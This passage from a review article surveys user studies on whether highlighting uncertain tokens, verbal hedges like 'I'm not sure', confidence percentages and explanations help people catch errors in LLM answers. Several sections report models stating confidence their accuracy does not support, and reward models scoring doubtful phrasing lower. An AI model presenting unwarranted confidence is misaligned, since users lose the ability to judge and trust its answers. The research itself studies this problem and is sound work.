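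Some of these errors are very hard to catch by comparing a model's answers with each other. Among claims that fewer than half of the comparison answers contradicted, the annotators judged 8.6 percent to be wrong. Most claims fall into this group, so it contains about two fifths of all the errors. The model's internal activations may contain signs of doubt that the text doesn't show. However, Zhang and colleagues trained their network to predict agreement among answers, so it is unclear how much the network can help with mistakes that the model repeats across answers.

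### Code completion

Vasconcelos and colleagues knew of no earlier experiment on whether highlighting unlikely tokens helps people. They gave 30 programmers at a large technology company three short Python tasks each, with a limit of ten minutes per task. Each task started from a flawed solution by Codex, an OpenAI model for writing code. Each programmer did one task without highlights, one with tokens highlighted if their probability was below 0.694, and one with highlights from what the researchers call an edit model.

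The edit model predicts which tokens a programmer will need to change. To build it, the researchers had six other programmers repair the same Codex solution for each task, then highlighted the tokens that at least four of the six had changed. They set the thresholds so that both methods highlighted about the same amount of text across the three tasks (205 and 203 characters).

| | No highlights | Token probability | Edit model |
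|---|---|---|---|
| Average time per task, in minutes | 9.3 | 9.6 | 8.6 |
| Share of tests the code passed | 38% | 30% | 50% |
| Characters added | 149 | 122 | 92 |
| Usefulness of the highlights, out of 7 | – | 2.9 | 3.9 |

Highlighting by token probability was not significantly better than no highlighting on any of these measures. Programmers were significantly faster with the edit model's highlights than with token probability highlights, but their speed advantage over no highlighting fell just short of significance. The differences in tests passed could be due to chance. The time limit makes both results harder to interpret, because 70 percent of programmers ran out of time with no highlights or with token probabilities, compared with 44 percent with the edit model.

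Programmers left 74 percent of the low-probability tokens unchanged when they were highlighted and 77 percent when they weren't, so the highlighting hardly affected what they did. They left 35 percent of the tokens that the edit model picked out unchanged when they were highlighted and 54 percent when they weren't. Programmers would have changed many of these anyway, but the highlights led them to change more.

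The programmers had good reason to ignore the highlights based on token probabilities. In a task about converting numbers to base 7, the only fault the tests could detect was an extra "0". The edit model highlighted that character, while the token probabilities highlighted correct words such as "class", "if" and "return". In another task, the token probabilities missed the word "end", which isn't a Python keyword. One programmer said of these highlights that "it was noise, so I completely ignored it".

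The edit model is almost an answer key, though, because it came from people who had already repaired the same code, so it is better treated as an estimate of what very good highlights could achieve than as a test of a tool someone could install. Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that companies could train a general version on records of what programmers change. Even these highlights got a middling usefulness rating. Some programmers said they knew where to look but not whether to delete something, add something or rewrite the line.

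The experiment also leaves open whether highlights can themselves cause overreliance. Removing the extra "0" was enough to pass the tests, but the code still failed in one case that the tests didn't cover. Three of the nine people with edit-model highlights on this task submitted this faulty code, as did three of ten with token-probability highlights and two of eleven with no highlights. Those with edit-model highlights submitted it sooner, but with so few people this could easily be chance. Since every solution contained errors, the experiment doesn't show how highlights affect people looking at correct code.

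### Product search

The most encouraging result comes from *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making* (Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues, 2025), in which participants imagined running a delivery service and had to choose between two SUVs. The better one had more cargo space for its length.

In their first experiment, 90 people chose between cars in five pairs, using either an ordinary search engine or a search tool built on OpenAI's GPT-3.5. For the last pair, the researchers picked a car that the model tended to get wrong, the 2020 Toyota 4Runner. The model often gave its cargo space with the rear seats up instead of folded down. On this pair, 93 percent of people with the search engine chose correctly, compared with 47 percent of people with the GPT-3.5 tool. On the other four pairs, the two groups did about equally well, and the GPT-3.5 group took roughly half as long.

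The second experiment tested highlighting on 120 people, who all used an LLM. The researchers switched to an older model, GPT-3, because OpenAI did not provide token probabilities for GPT-3.5 at the time. They colored only the measurements. A number was red if its token probability was 50 percent or lower and green if it was higher. For a figure like 47.2, they used the probability of the "47". One group saw both colors, another saw only the red, and a third saw plain text.

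On two easy pairs, all three groups did well. On the difficult pair, 26 percent of people with plain text chose correctly, compared with 58 percent of those with both colors and 53 percent of those with red only. Both improvements were statistically significant. Someone guessing between the two cars would be right half the time, so the colors roughly cancelled out the harm that the AI's mistake did on average. However, over 40 percent of people who saw them still chose the wrong car.

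The gain came largely from people asking follow-up questions. Of the 31 people who saw the color highlighting and began the difficult task by asking for the full comparison, 15 made a meaningful follow-up query. On the second easy pair, where the AI's answer was right, 5 of 24 did. With plain text, 19 people asked for the full comparison on both pairs, but only two ever followed up. All 19 were right on the easy pair and wrong on the difficult one.

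This is consistent with better discrimination, since people with colors checked more than twice as often when the answer was wrong. The extra queries took some time. People rated the colored versions slightly lower for reliability and search experience, but the differences weren't significant.

However, Spatharioti and colleagues designed their experiment so that the highlights would work. In a hidden instruction, they gave the model the true measurements for every query except the first one in the difficult task. That first answer tended to contain a mistake to which the model had assigned a low probability, and any later query tended to return the correct measurements. The experiment is good evidence that people will act on a reliable warning when checking is easy. But it provides little evidence about how often token probabilities provide such a warning, or what happens when a second query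 returns the same mistake.

### Medical questions

Villavicencio and colleagues used a current model's scores with little or no change. They asked 192 people eight difficult yes-or-no questions about medicine. Most of the participants had university degrees, and none had a medical job. Everyone saw the same answers from GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, and half of these answers were wrong. People could follow links in the answer or use a search panel before deciding.

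One group of 48 saw no uncertainty scores. A second saw the red word highlighting described above. A third saw a diagram of the reasoning, with a main claim, the arguments for and against it, and a percentage for each. A fourth saw one percentage for the whole answer. The researchers got the percentages for the last two designs by prompting the LLM to generate them.

| | No scores | Words | Reasoning steps | Whole answer |
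|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI, all questions | 67.4% | 73.0% | 66.9% | 65.7% |
| Agreed with the AI, AI right | 82.7% | 88.6% | 82.0% | 76.6% |
| Agreed with the AI, AI wrong | 51.7% | 57.3% | 51.9% | 55.1% |
| Final answer correct | 65.7% | 64.8% | 64.6% | 61.7% |
| Confidence in own answer, out of 5 | 4.25 | 4.16 | 3.96 | 4.09 |

None of the designs significantly changed accuracy. Word highlighting significantly increased agreement with the AI, from 67.4 to 73.0 percent, which is the opposite of what a warning should do. The evidence for this increase is not strong, because the two confidence intervals overlap a good deal. Agreement rose by about six points both when the AI was right and when it was wrong, so people got no better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones.

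Accuracy stayed the same because the AI was wrong half the time. If the AI had been right nine times out of ten, the same rates would have given about 84 percent correct answers with word highlighting and 79 percent with no scores. As in the used-car experiment, the gain would have come only from following the AI more. In Bo and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, highlighting reduced overreliance but made people more likely to reject correct answers.

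The scores for reasoning steps, by contrast, left agreement unchanged but reduced checking. People who saw these scores clicked links on 31.8 percent of questions, compared with 55.7 percent for people with no scores, and searched the web on 24.7 percent, compared with 34.2 percent. They also said more often that they had based their answer on the AI. Word highlighting and whole-answer scores didn't significantly reduce either kind of checking.

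The direction of the link result is more trustworthy than its size. Villavicencio and colleagues split the reasoning-step figure of 31.8 percent by whether the AI was right, but they report link clicks on 11.8 and 20.4 percent of questions, which can't average to 31.8. One of their intervals for link clicks also goes above 100 percent, so some of the figures may be clicks per hundred questions.

The researchers suspect that the diagram replaced outside checking because people felt they could judge the answer from it alone. That is plausible, but the diagram also contained arguments that the other groups didn't see in that form. The designs differed in how finely they divided the answer, where the scores came from, and how the scores looked. Villavicencio and colleagues defend this as realistic, since each level of detail calls for its own method, but it means that the level of detail may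 not have caused the differences in results.

Less checking didn't noticeably reduce accuracy here, perhaps because the answers to these questions were so hard to check. One participant reported searching the web carefully and being very confident in the results, but got only half the questions right. Some of the links in the AI's answers were broken or irrelevant.

### Why highlighting helped in one setting and not in another

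These results depend partly on how well the highlights matched actual errors. In the car experiment, the researchers made low probability coincide with error. In the programming experiment, the highlights that changed people's behavior were based on other people's corrections. Highlights based on raw token probabilities, which were used in the medical experiment and the other half of the programming experiment, didn't improve people's results.

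Better highlights may not be enough, though. In *QE4PE* (Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025), 42 professional translators corrected machine translations with several kinds of highlighting on likely errors. Highlights made by people and by software differed only modestly in their effects. How well highlights worked depended heavily on the subject matter, the language and the translator's speed. Professionals who read every sentence anyway may have less to gain from highlights.

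The number of highlights also matters. The shoppers saw color only on the few measurements they needed for their decision. In the medical answers, any word could turn red. Some people found the colors a useful guide to what to check, while others called them "visual noise". The threshold setting was supposed to prevent this, but readers have to choose a cutoff for a score they may not understand. Several participants said they couldn't tell how the system had arrived at its scores.

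Highlighting also suits some mistakes better than others. A wrong cargo volume is a single number, so one red mark can show exactly where the problem is. But an answer to a medical question may leave out something important, which highlighting can't mark. Its conclusion may also not follow from the facts, and highlighting could miss this because each word might still be quite likely given the words before it.

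Finally, people need something useful to do about a highlight. The shoppers could type another query and get the right figure within seconds, but the programmers often couldn't tell what was wrong with the highlighted code. *U-Lens* (Mei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system designed to address this problem. It ranks the doubtful parts of a long answer, gives a reason for each doubt, and suggests a next step, such as searching the web or asking another model.

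The researchers tested U-Lens on 18 people, mostly students, who had to check a long answer before passing it on to a teammate. They could check only five things. Each person also did the task with a simpler display that labeled every sentence as having low, medium or high support. Both displays used the same method to estimate support.

| | Sentence labels | U-Lens |
|---|---|---|
| Total time, in minutes | 28.8 | 22.3 |
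| Checks spent on parts with no error, out of 5 | 1.75 | 0.13 |
| Correct judgments on the five checks | 62.5% | 72.5% |

People finished faster with U-Lens and wasted far fewer checks, but the difference in correct judgments wasn't significant. This suggests that U-Lens helped people find errors more than it helped them decide whether something was an error. With so few participants, the study could have missed a real improvement in judgment. U-Lens also added several features at once, so we can't tell how much of the benefit came from the suggested next steps and how much from the ranking or the smaller targets.

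Participants took the main recommended action in 48 percent of their checks, so they weren't following the recommendations blindly. Most found this design less work than the sentence labels, though several complained about how much text the explanations contained. One person thought plain labels could be enough for simple facts like dates, and that the explanations helped more with questions of cause and effect.

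### Readers may take plain text as checked

Zhang and colleagues warn that when a design highlights only part of an answer, readers may reasonably infer that the rest has been checked. The danger is greatest with mistakes that a model makes consistently, because these aren't highlighted.

Some U-Lens users described paying less attention to the unmarked text. One said of an error in an unmarked sentence that "there is no way I would verify that sentence", and another admitted to not reading the unmarked parts very carefully. One participant did the opposite and, when not in a hurry, spent extra effort looking for problems the system might have missed. Six of the 18 participants worried that the system's suggestions would break up or narrow their reading.

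The same cause might explain why agreement rose among people with word highlighting in the medical experiment. If a wrong answer contains a few red words and many plain ones, the plain ones could reassure readers. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest something similar, but they didn't test it in their experiment.

Explicit signs of confidence carry a similar risk. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight chatbot users about possible confidence displays. One took high confidence to mean that the system had already checked its answer ("you double-checked, you verified"), so she saw no need to check it herself. A green highlight based on token probability invites the same mistake, because the system hasn't checked anything. In the car experiment, adding green highlights to the red ones didn't make people do worse, but the researchers had made sure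 that high-probability measurements were usually right.

*HoT* (2025) studies highlights that mark the facts supporting an answer instead of the doubtful parts. These helped people recognize right answers but also tended to make wrong answers look right. As a possible remedy, the researchers had a second LLM rate each highlight so that an interface could fade the weaker ones. It gave low ratings to 13.8 percent of the highlights in wrong answers and 6.0 percent of those in right answers. But it gave high ratings to 73 percent of the highlights in wrong answers, so most of the misleading highlighting would remain.

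Another option is to color every phrase according to how likely it is to be true. In *Facilitating Human-LLM Collaboration through Factuality Scores and Source Attributions* (2024), people preferred this design. It raised their trust overall but lowered it among those who had initially thought the answer was accurate. However, the researchers wrote both the answer and the scores by hand, and trust ratings don't show whether anyone would have caught more mistakes.

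To test this directly, researchers could plant errors in the unhighlighted parts of an answer, show the highlights to only some readers, and compare how many in each group find the errors. None of these experiments did that. Until one does, the safest advice probably comes from Zhang and colleagues, who recommend telling readers that low uncertainty doesn't guarantee correctness and avoiding any visual style that makes unmarked text look verified.

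## Uncertainty stated in words

A chatbot can also express doubt inside the answer with a verbal uncertainty marker, such as "I'm not sure, but" or "probably". Unlike a colored highlight, these markers need no special display and still work when a phone reads the answer aloud. But they usually cover a whole answer or claim, so they don't show readers which word to check. The markers are also vague. Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, point out that "I believe the answer is apple" could reasonably mean 30 or 70 percent confidence.

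### How a system can produce a marker

One way to state uncertainty in words is to estimate the model's confidence first and then choose wording to match. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, did this for multiple-choice questions using the probabilities the model gave to the tokens A, B, C and D. For short answers, they showed the model its own answer, asked whether it was true or false, and used the probability of "true". They then prompted the model for an explanation that opened with wording for low, medium or high confidence. Both estimates avoid one weakness of word highlighting, where a word's probability can fall merely because other phrasings would also be correct.

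*Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) describes a method in which an LLM rewrites a finished answer using hedging words from a list that pairs each word with the confidence it conveys. Other LLMs supplied those confidence levels, so the list may not match how people read the words.

A simpler method is to prompt the model to hedge when it is uncertain, which works even if the company behind the model hides its token probabilities. The developer can also ask for a confidence rating as a separate step. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found that models report more confidence in an answer when it appears as their own than when the same answer appears as the user's. Calibration, the match between stated confidence and the rate of being right, improved when the answer was presented as the user's.

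The third route is training. Tao and colleagues had a small open model, Qwen3-8B, answer each training question ten times and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. They sorted the results into five levels of confidence and trained the model on 8,000 example answers worded to match. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) describes a scheme that rewards the model when a listener accepts a right answer and penalizes it when the listener accepts a wrong answer or rejects a right one.

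Ordinary training tends to discourage AI models from expressing doubt. *Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) examined a reward model, software that scores answers during training in place of human raters. It gave plain statements an average score of 4.03, phrases that stress certainty 0.82, and doubtful phrases −1.86. Human raters also chose doubtful text slightly less often than plain text.

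### An experiment with randomly placed doubt

A marker can only help if people act on it. In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) recruited 404 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk to test whether they would. Each person answered eight difficult yes-or-no questions about medicine and could use any source. Three of the four groups also saw answers, with links, from a fictional search engine called "AI System A". These answers came from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing in July 2023. The researchers picked the questions so that four of the answers were right and four wrong.

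One group saw answers that opened with a plain "Yes" or "No". In the second group, half the answers opened with first-person doubt, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems like". In the third, half opened with impersonal doubt, such as "It's not clear, but it seems like". The fourth group had no AI. The rest of each answer was the same across the three AI groups. The researchers randomly chose which answers would express doubt, regardless of whether they were right.

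| | No marker | First person | Impersonal | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% | 58.4% |
| Final answer correct | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% | 74.2% |
| Confidence in the AI's answer, out of 5 | 3.95 | 3.66 | 3.80 | – |
| Confidence in own answer, out of 5 | 4.30 | 4.34 | 4.27 | 4.22 |
| Said they used the AI's answer | 77.3% | 64.8% | 72.3% | – |
| Said they read the AI's links | 74.7% | 85.5% | 81.7% | – |
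| Said they searched the internet | 19.1% | 27.0% | 23.2% | 92.9% |
| Willingness to use the system, out of 5 | 3.25 | 2.91 | 3.36 | – |

(The figure for people without AI in the first row shows how often they reached the AI's answer on their own.)

Expressing doubt in the first person significantly reduced people's agreement with the AI and raised their accuracy by nine points. It also lowered their confidence in the AI's answers and their willingness to use the system. Expressing doubt impersonally also reduced agreement and raised accuracy, but those differences could be due to chance.

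The three groups with AI didn't differ significantly in which sources they used. But within the two groups that saw markers, people reported using the AI's answer less often when it included a marker (57 percent of the time instead of 73 with first-person doubt, and 63 instead of 80 with impersonal doubt). First-person markers also raised reported internet searches from 23 to 34 percent. The reports about links may be unreliable, because in the raw data people said they had used the links on about two thirds of the questions but clicked one on only about a third. One participant said they assumed the AI's answer was right if a link's title matched it.

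Kim and colleagues also ran an exploratory analysis that separates the AI's right answers from its wrong ones.

| | Agreed, AI right | Agreed, AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 77.9% | 35.3% |
| Group without markers | 88.5% | 67.0% |
| First-person group, unmarked answers | 92.2% | 56.4% |
| First-person group, marked answers | 89.2% | 48.0% |
| Impersonal group, unmarked answers | 94.8% | 67.2% |
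| Impersonal group, marked answers | 83.1% | 52.0% |

Impersonal doubt had the larger effect on individual answers. Across right and wrong answers together, it reduced agreement from 84.7 to 70.9 percent, a statistically significant drop, while first-person doubt reduced it from 79.5 to 73.4 percent, which was not significant. The first-person group did better overall partly because it also accepted fewer of the wrong answers that carried no expression of doubt.

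The first-person wording, "I'm not sure," may have made people more careful with the system as a whole. When asked why the system expressed doubt, 21 percent of the first-person group pointed to its own limitations, compared with 7 percent of the impersonal group. The impersonal group more often blamed conflicting information or hard questions. But nobody tested whether the wording had this effect, and the two groups may have differed by chance.

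People in the impersonal group accepted unmarked wrong answers almost exactly as often as people who never saw a marker, so there is no sign here that expressing doubt about some answers made the others more convincing. But the markers appeared on half the answers, without any pattern, which gave people little reason to assume that unmarked answers had been checked.

Kim and colleagues placed the uncertainty markers at random, so a marker gave no clue about whether an answer was right. Because the marked and unmarked versions of each answer also contained the same information, the experiment shows that people respond to the words themselves. The markers still reduced agreement with wrong answers more than with right ones, and that difference must have come from what people already knew or looked up. The experiment can't show how people would treat a marker that usually appeared on mistakes.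 They might learn to heed it more, but they might also become less careful with unmarked answers.

### What doubt about a right answer costs

An uncertainty marker on a right answer gives people a reason to reject it. In the first-person group, markers lowered people's accuracy by 3.0 percentage points when the AI was right and raised it by 8.4 points when the AI was wrong. These markers therefore increase correct decisions only if fewer than about 74 percent of the marked answers are right, since 8.4 / (8.4 + 3.0) = 0.74. Impersonal markers lowered accuracy by 11.7 points when the AI was right and raised it by 15.2 when it was wrong, so their threshold is about 57 percent.

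If an AI is right nine times out of ten and expresses doubt at random, users would make about two fewer correct decisions for every hundred first-person expressions of doubt, and about nine fewer for every hundred impersonal ones. These are rough figures from an exploratory analysis, but they show why the accuracy of the answers marked as doubtful matters more than the AI's overall accuracy. An AI that is right 90 percent of the time can still improve users' decisions by expressing doubt if it does so only for answers that are about as likely to be wrong as right.

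The yes-or-no format also makes markers look more effective than they would in tasks like the meal experiment, where people who noticed a mistake still had to find the right answer.

### How people read doubtful and confident phrases

Zhou and colleagues came closer to testing a reliable marker, using phrases that models from 2023 often produced. They first showed 25 people trivia questions about the capitals of obscure countries, with only the opening words of an AI's answer. Participants could rely on the answer or choose to look it up later. They relied on about 90 percent of the answers that opened with phrases like "I'm certain it's" and looked up about 90 percent of those with doubtful openings. They also relied on about 90 percent of plain statements, so leaving out a marker had much the same effect as claiming to be certain.

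New groups of 25 people then played 50 rounds in which they saw the whole answer and learned afterwards whether they had chosen well. They gained a point for relying on a right answer, lost one for relying on a wrong answer, and got nothing for looking the answer up. In one group, confident phrases appeared only with right answers and doubtful phrases only with wrong ones. People in this group made the correct choice 97 percent of the time, and after about 20 rounds they almost never relied on an answer with a doubtful phrase.

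That result is impressive, but the conditions were ideal. No model's markers are that reliable, and looking something up took no effort in the game. The researchers also excluded the lowest-scoring fifth of participants to remove people who weren't trying, which would have raised the average.

Two other groups saw five misleading markers during the first 20 rounds, followed by 30 rounds of perfectly reliable ones.

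| | First 20 rounds | Last 30 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Confident phrases on five wrong answers | 76% | 86% |
| Doubtful phrases on five right answers | 66% | 98% |

False alarms did more harm at first, but people recovered from them completely. Thirty rounds after a few confident mistakes, however, people were still making worse choices than the group with reliable markers. This is a decent argument for making a system err towards expressing doubt if people will use it for a long time, although the evidence comes from small groups playing a short game.

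The same phrase can also have different effects in different settings, so developers can't assume that a phrase that worked in one product will work the same way in another. In *REL-A.I* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024), 50 people in each of three experiments played a similar game with several AI agents. They relied less on moderately confident phrases such as "I believe it's" when the agent usually sounded certain than when it usually sounded unsure. People seem to judge a phrase against the agent's normal tone. Participants also relied more on answers to questions that involved calculation. Opening with a greeting like "I'm happy to help!" raised reliance by only 1.7 percent on average.

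Steyvers and colleagues measured how far readers' confidence in an LLM's answers differs from the model's internal confidence. Their 301 participants read a question and an LLM's explanation of its answer, then estimated the probability that the answer was right. Their "calibration gap" is the difference between how closely these estimates match the model's accuracy and how closely its internal confidence does. The "discrimination gap" is the difference between how well the readers' estimates and the model's confidence separate right answers from wrong ones.

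People overestimated the models' accuracy when they read ordinary explanations. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. The researchers then varied the length and confidence of the wording, and both gaps narrowed when the wording matched the model's internal confidence.

This is the best evidence here that calibrated wording can help people tell correct answers from incorrect ones, instead of only making them warier. However, both gaps are based on people's estimates, not on how much they relied on the answers. The researchers also chose questions spread fairly evenly over levels of model confidence, so participants saw many more doubtful answers than most users would.

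### Whether models' words match their accuracy

In everyday chatbots, the model itself has to produce the phrases that signal confidence or doubt, and early models did this poorly. When Zhou and colleagues prompted nine models from 2023 in various ways, 47 percent of the answers with confident phrases were wrong. Doubtful phrases were more useful, since only 32 percent of the answers with them were right.

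Tao and colleagues repeated the exercise with models from 2025 on SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions with short answers. They used a small program trained on human judgments to convert each answer's wording into a confidence score, and counted refusals as zero confidence. They then calculated how well the scores separated right answers from wrong ones. A result of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 means every right answer scored higher than every wrong one.

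| | Words, plain question | Words, told to hedge | Stated number |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.72 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| GPT-5 nano | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.62 | 0.82 | 0.49 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.56 |

When GPT-5 and Llama 4 Maverick were asked a plain question, their wording did not help readers judge whether an answer was likely to be correct. An instruction to hedge when uncertain helped Claude Sonnet 4 a great deal and GPT-5 hardly at all. Stating uncertainty as a number worked much better than words for GPT-5 and much worse for Claude Sonnet 4, so developers have to test the particular model they use. Training improved Qwen3-8B from 0.48 to 0.58 on these questions and from 0.50 to 0.73 on another set, without any instruction to hedge.

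It isn't clear whether reasoning before answering helps. Tao and colleagues found that it made GPT-5's wording more accurate. Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, found the opposite in three open models that had to reason through a problem and state a numerical confidence at the same time. These results may not conflict, since the models, tasks and form of confidence all differed.

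A model's tone only partly reflects its uncertainty. Ji, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations*, found that a single direction in a model's internal activations controls how doubtful its text sounds. This direction correlates only moderately with how much the model's answers vary in meaning, which is a measure of its uncertainty. Miao and Ungar likewise found separate signals for accuracy and stated confidence. They substantially improved calibration with a method that uses the accuracy signal to adjust the model's stated confidence.

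Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested whether each model at least uses phrases consistently in its own way. They tested 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 11 sets of questions. For each phrase, they calculated a model's average internal confidence in the sentences containing it, measured by how rarely its repeated answers contradicted those sentences. For GPT-5, this average was off by 0.11 on new questions from the same set, but by 0.26 on questions from other sets. "Probably" may therefore express a different level of confidence on a medical question than on a history question.

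The models ranked phrases in a fairly similar order across tasks, but much of that consistency came from sentences with no marker. Without those sentences, the rank correlation for Qwen3-32B fell from 0.88 to 0.27. The presence of a marker may therefore be more informative to a reader than the choice of marker, which favors using one clear expression of doubt over many finely graded ones.

The same words can also mean different things when LLMs and people use them. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, collected human ratings for 115 phrases and compared the ratings with how LLMs use the phrases. They report that LLMs often use words like "possible" with much less uncertainty than people assume. Readers who take such a word in its usual sense would then reject too many right answers. The researchers propose using a model's record of right and wrong answers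 to work out what confidence each of its phrases stands for.

A model can put a good estimate into the wrong words. Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026), in *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, gave nine models sets of probabilities and had them choose from seven phrases, ranging from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain". The models usually chose the same phrase when given the same input again, but the order of their phrases often contradicted the order of the probabilities. They did even worse at describing how uncertain a prediction was, and supplying the correct summary figures didn't solve the problem. Most of the models were small, though one was GPT-5.4. A developer could avoid this step by having ordinary software pick the phrase from a fixed table.

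### Words compared with numbers

A percentage is more precise than a phrase, but it can be wrong in the same ways. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models stated 88 percent confidence on average and were right 79 percent of the time. Their confidence also varied less with question difficulty than their accuracy did. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested six leading models on the narrow task of guessing an author's age. For five of them, stated confidence did not usefully indicate whether the guess was right.

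Warren and colleagues compared ways of expressing confidence in an experiment with 5,151 Americans. Each person saw one chatbot answer about gardening, physics or medicine. Depending on the group, confidence appeared as a label such as "high confidence", the same label in a more prominent bubble, a percentage (85% or 30%), or a sentence within the answer that either cited agreement among experts or advised double-checking.

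On a five-point scale, people rated the accuracy of high-confidence answers at 3.77 and low-confidence answers at 3.62. The form of the indicator made no significant difference to this rating. The gap is strikingly small, given that the low percentage meant the answer was more likely wrong than right. The sentences came with icons for sources and the other confidence indicators didn't, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of form. People also only rated a screenshot and didn't have to act on the answer.

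Most of the eight chatbot users interviewed preferred percentages because they seemed more exact. But some read the figure as the chance that the answer was right, and others as the share of the answer that was accurate or came from the source. Several switched between meanings within an interview. So a percentage can look precise and still leave readers unsure what it measures. A statement such as "I couldn't find a reliable source for this date" avoids that problem.

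### Doubt that leads to a check

An uncertainty marker is most useful when it gets people to look at the evidence. *Verbalized Uncertainty and Citation Match in LLM Question Answering* (Sohn, Hong and Park, 2025) tested this in a pilot where six people answered trivia questions with a chatbot whose answers were right half the time. Some answers opened with "I'm not sure", and every answer had a button that opened a source, which either supported the answer or was unrelated to it.

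People opened the source 70 percent of the time when the answer expressed doubt and 30 percent when it didn't. Expressing doubt lowered acceptance from 60 to 50 percent when the source didn't match the answer, and from 63 to 57 percent when it did. Among the answers whose sources they opened, people accepted 58 percent when the source matched and 16 percent when it didn't.

The increase in checking is large, but a sample of six is too small to establish much, and the researchers report no significance tests. The acceptance figures also seem inconsistent. They imply that when people hadn't opened the source, they accepted almost every answer with a mismatched source but only about 62 percent of those with a matching one. It is hard to see how they could have told the two apart. An answer with a mismatched source can still be right, and the researchers don't report acceptance separately for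 right and wrong answers.

Still, the pattern agrees with what some of Kim and colleagues' participants said. Eleven reported that the system's expressions of uncertainty led them to check its links, and 13 that these led them to search for themselves. Verbal markers are therefore most likely to help when they appear only on answers that have a real chance of being wrong, and when the reader can check those answers. A fixed disclaimer under every answer doesn't show readers which ones to check. A warning such as "I'm not sure about this dose" is much more useful next to a link to the drug's official label, where the reader can find the right figure.

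## Explanations and the conditions under which they help

Chatbots usually give reasons with their answers, which could let readers check an answer without opening a source. Some reasons justify the answer, for example by giving the populations of Brazil and South America to show that less than two thirds of the continent's people live in Brazil. Others describe how the system reached its answer, for example by marking the words that led a program to classify a review as positive. Chatbots mostly give justifications. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* that these don't necessarily reflect the process inside the model.

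In many experiments, explanations have made people more likely to accept an AI's answers, whether right or wrong. Explanations are meant to help people spot wrong answers by showing the bad reasons given for them, such as a false fact or a step that doesn't follow.

### An early test with reviews and logic questions

Several early experiments found that people made better decisions when an AI explained its recommendations. Bansal, Wu and colleagues noticed in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020) that the AI in these experiments was usually much more accurate than the people. In one experiment on fake hotel reviews, people were right 51 percent of the time alone and 75 percent with the AI's help, while the AI alone was right 87 percent of the time. Explanations could therefore raise accuracy just by getting people to accept more of the AI's answers, as in the used-car experiment.

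Bansal and colleagues therefore chose questions on which people and the AI did about equally well. They recruited 1,626 crowdworkers for three tasks: judging whether beer reviews were positive, judging whether book reviews were positive, and answering logic questions from a law school admission test. The AI was right on 84 percent of the reviews and 65 percent of the logic questions. Everyone with AI help saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence as a percentage. Some also saw an explanation, which was highlighted text for the reviews and a short written argument for the logic questions.

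People with AI help were more accurate than either people or the AI alone, which researchers call complementary performance. But adding explanations didn't significantly improve accuracy over showing just the AI's confidence percentage. On the beer reviews, people were right 89 percent of the time with the percentage alone and 88 percent when they also saw an explanation of the AI's choice. For beer reviews and logic questions, these explanations tended to raise accuracy when the AI was right and lower it when the AI was wrong.

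The book reviews were a partial exception, since explanations raised accuracy by about 5 percent when the AI was wrong. Most people could judge those reviews correctly by themselves, and they learned after each one whether they had been right. They may have noticed early on that this AI made obvious mistakes.

The researchers also tried giving evidence for the other option whenever the AI's confidence was low. People then agreed with the AI less on those questions, but their overall accuracy didn't significantly improve, even when one of the researchers picked the highlighted phrases by hand. Still, on the beer reviews, 70 percent of people who saw the handpicked phrases found the AI's help useful, compared with 57 percent of those who saw only the confidence percentage.

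### Weighing the effort of checking

One possible reason for these results is that people don't think about explanations unless something makes them. Another possible reason is that checking an explanation is often about as much work as solving the problem, in which case the explanation gives people no new reason to check (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022, *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*).

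In their cost-benefit model, someone who sees an AI's answer can solve the problem herself, check the answer (using an explanation if there is one), or accept it. Solving and checking take effort but make a correct final answer more likely, while accepting takes almost no effort but keeps the AI's mistakes. People weigh these tradeoffs, not necessarily consciously, and choose the option that seems most worthwhile.

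Vasconcelos and colleagues state this in words, but it can also be written as a formula. Suppose the AI is right with probability *p*, a right answer is worth *v* to the user, and checking takes effort worth *c* and always leads to the right answer. Accepting the AI's answer is then worth *pv* on average, and checking it is worth *v* − *c*, so checking is worthwhile only if *c* is less than (1 − *p*)*v*. If the AI is right 80 percent of the time, checking is worth up to 10 cents of effort when a right answer earns 50 cents, but only a fifth of a cent when it earns one cent.

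The formula also implies that people have less reason to check a more accurate AI. If the AI is right 98 percent of the time, checking is worth only one cent of effort even with the 50-cent reward. People would keep using an explanation only if it were extremely easy to check.

### The maze experiments

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested the model in five studies with 731 people in total. Participants had to work out which of four exits they could reach from the start of a maze. A simulated AI recommended an exit and was right about 80 percent of the time. Some people also saw the AI's path to that exit as an explanation. When the AI was wrong, its path went through a wall. Easy mazes measured 10 by 10 squares, medium ones 25 by 25 and hard ones 50 by 50.

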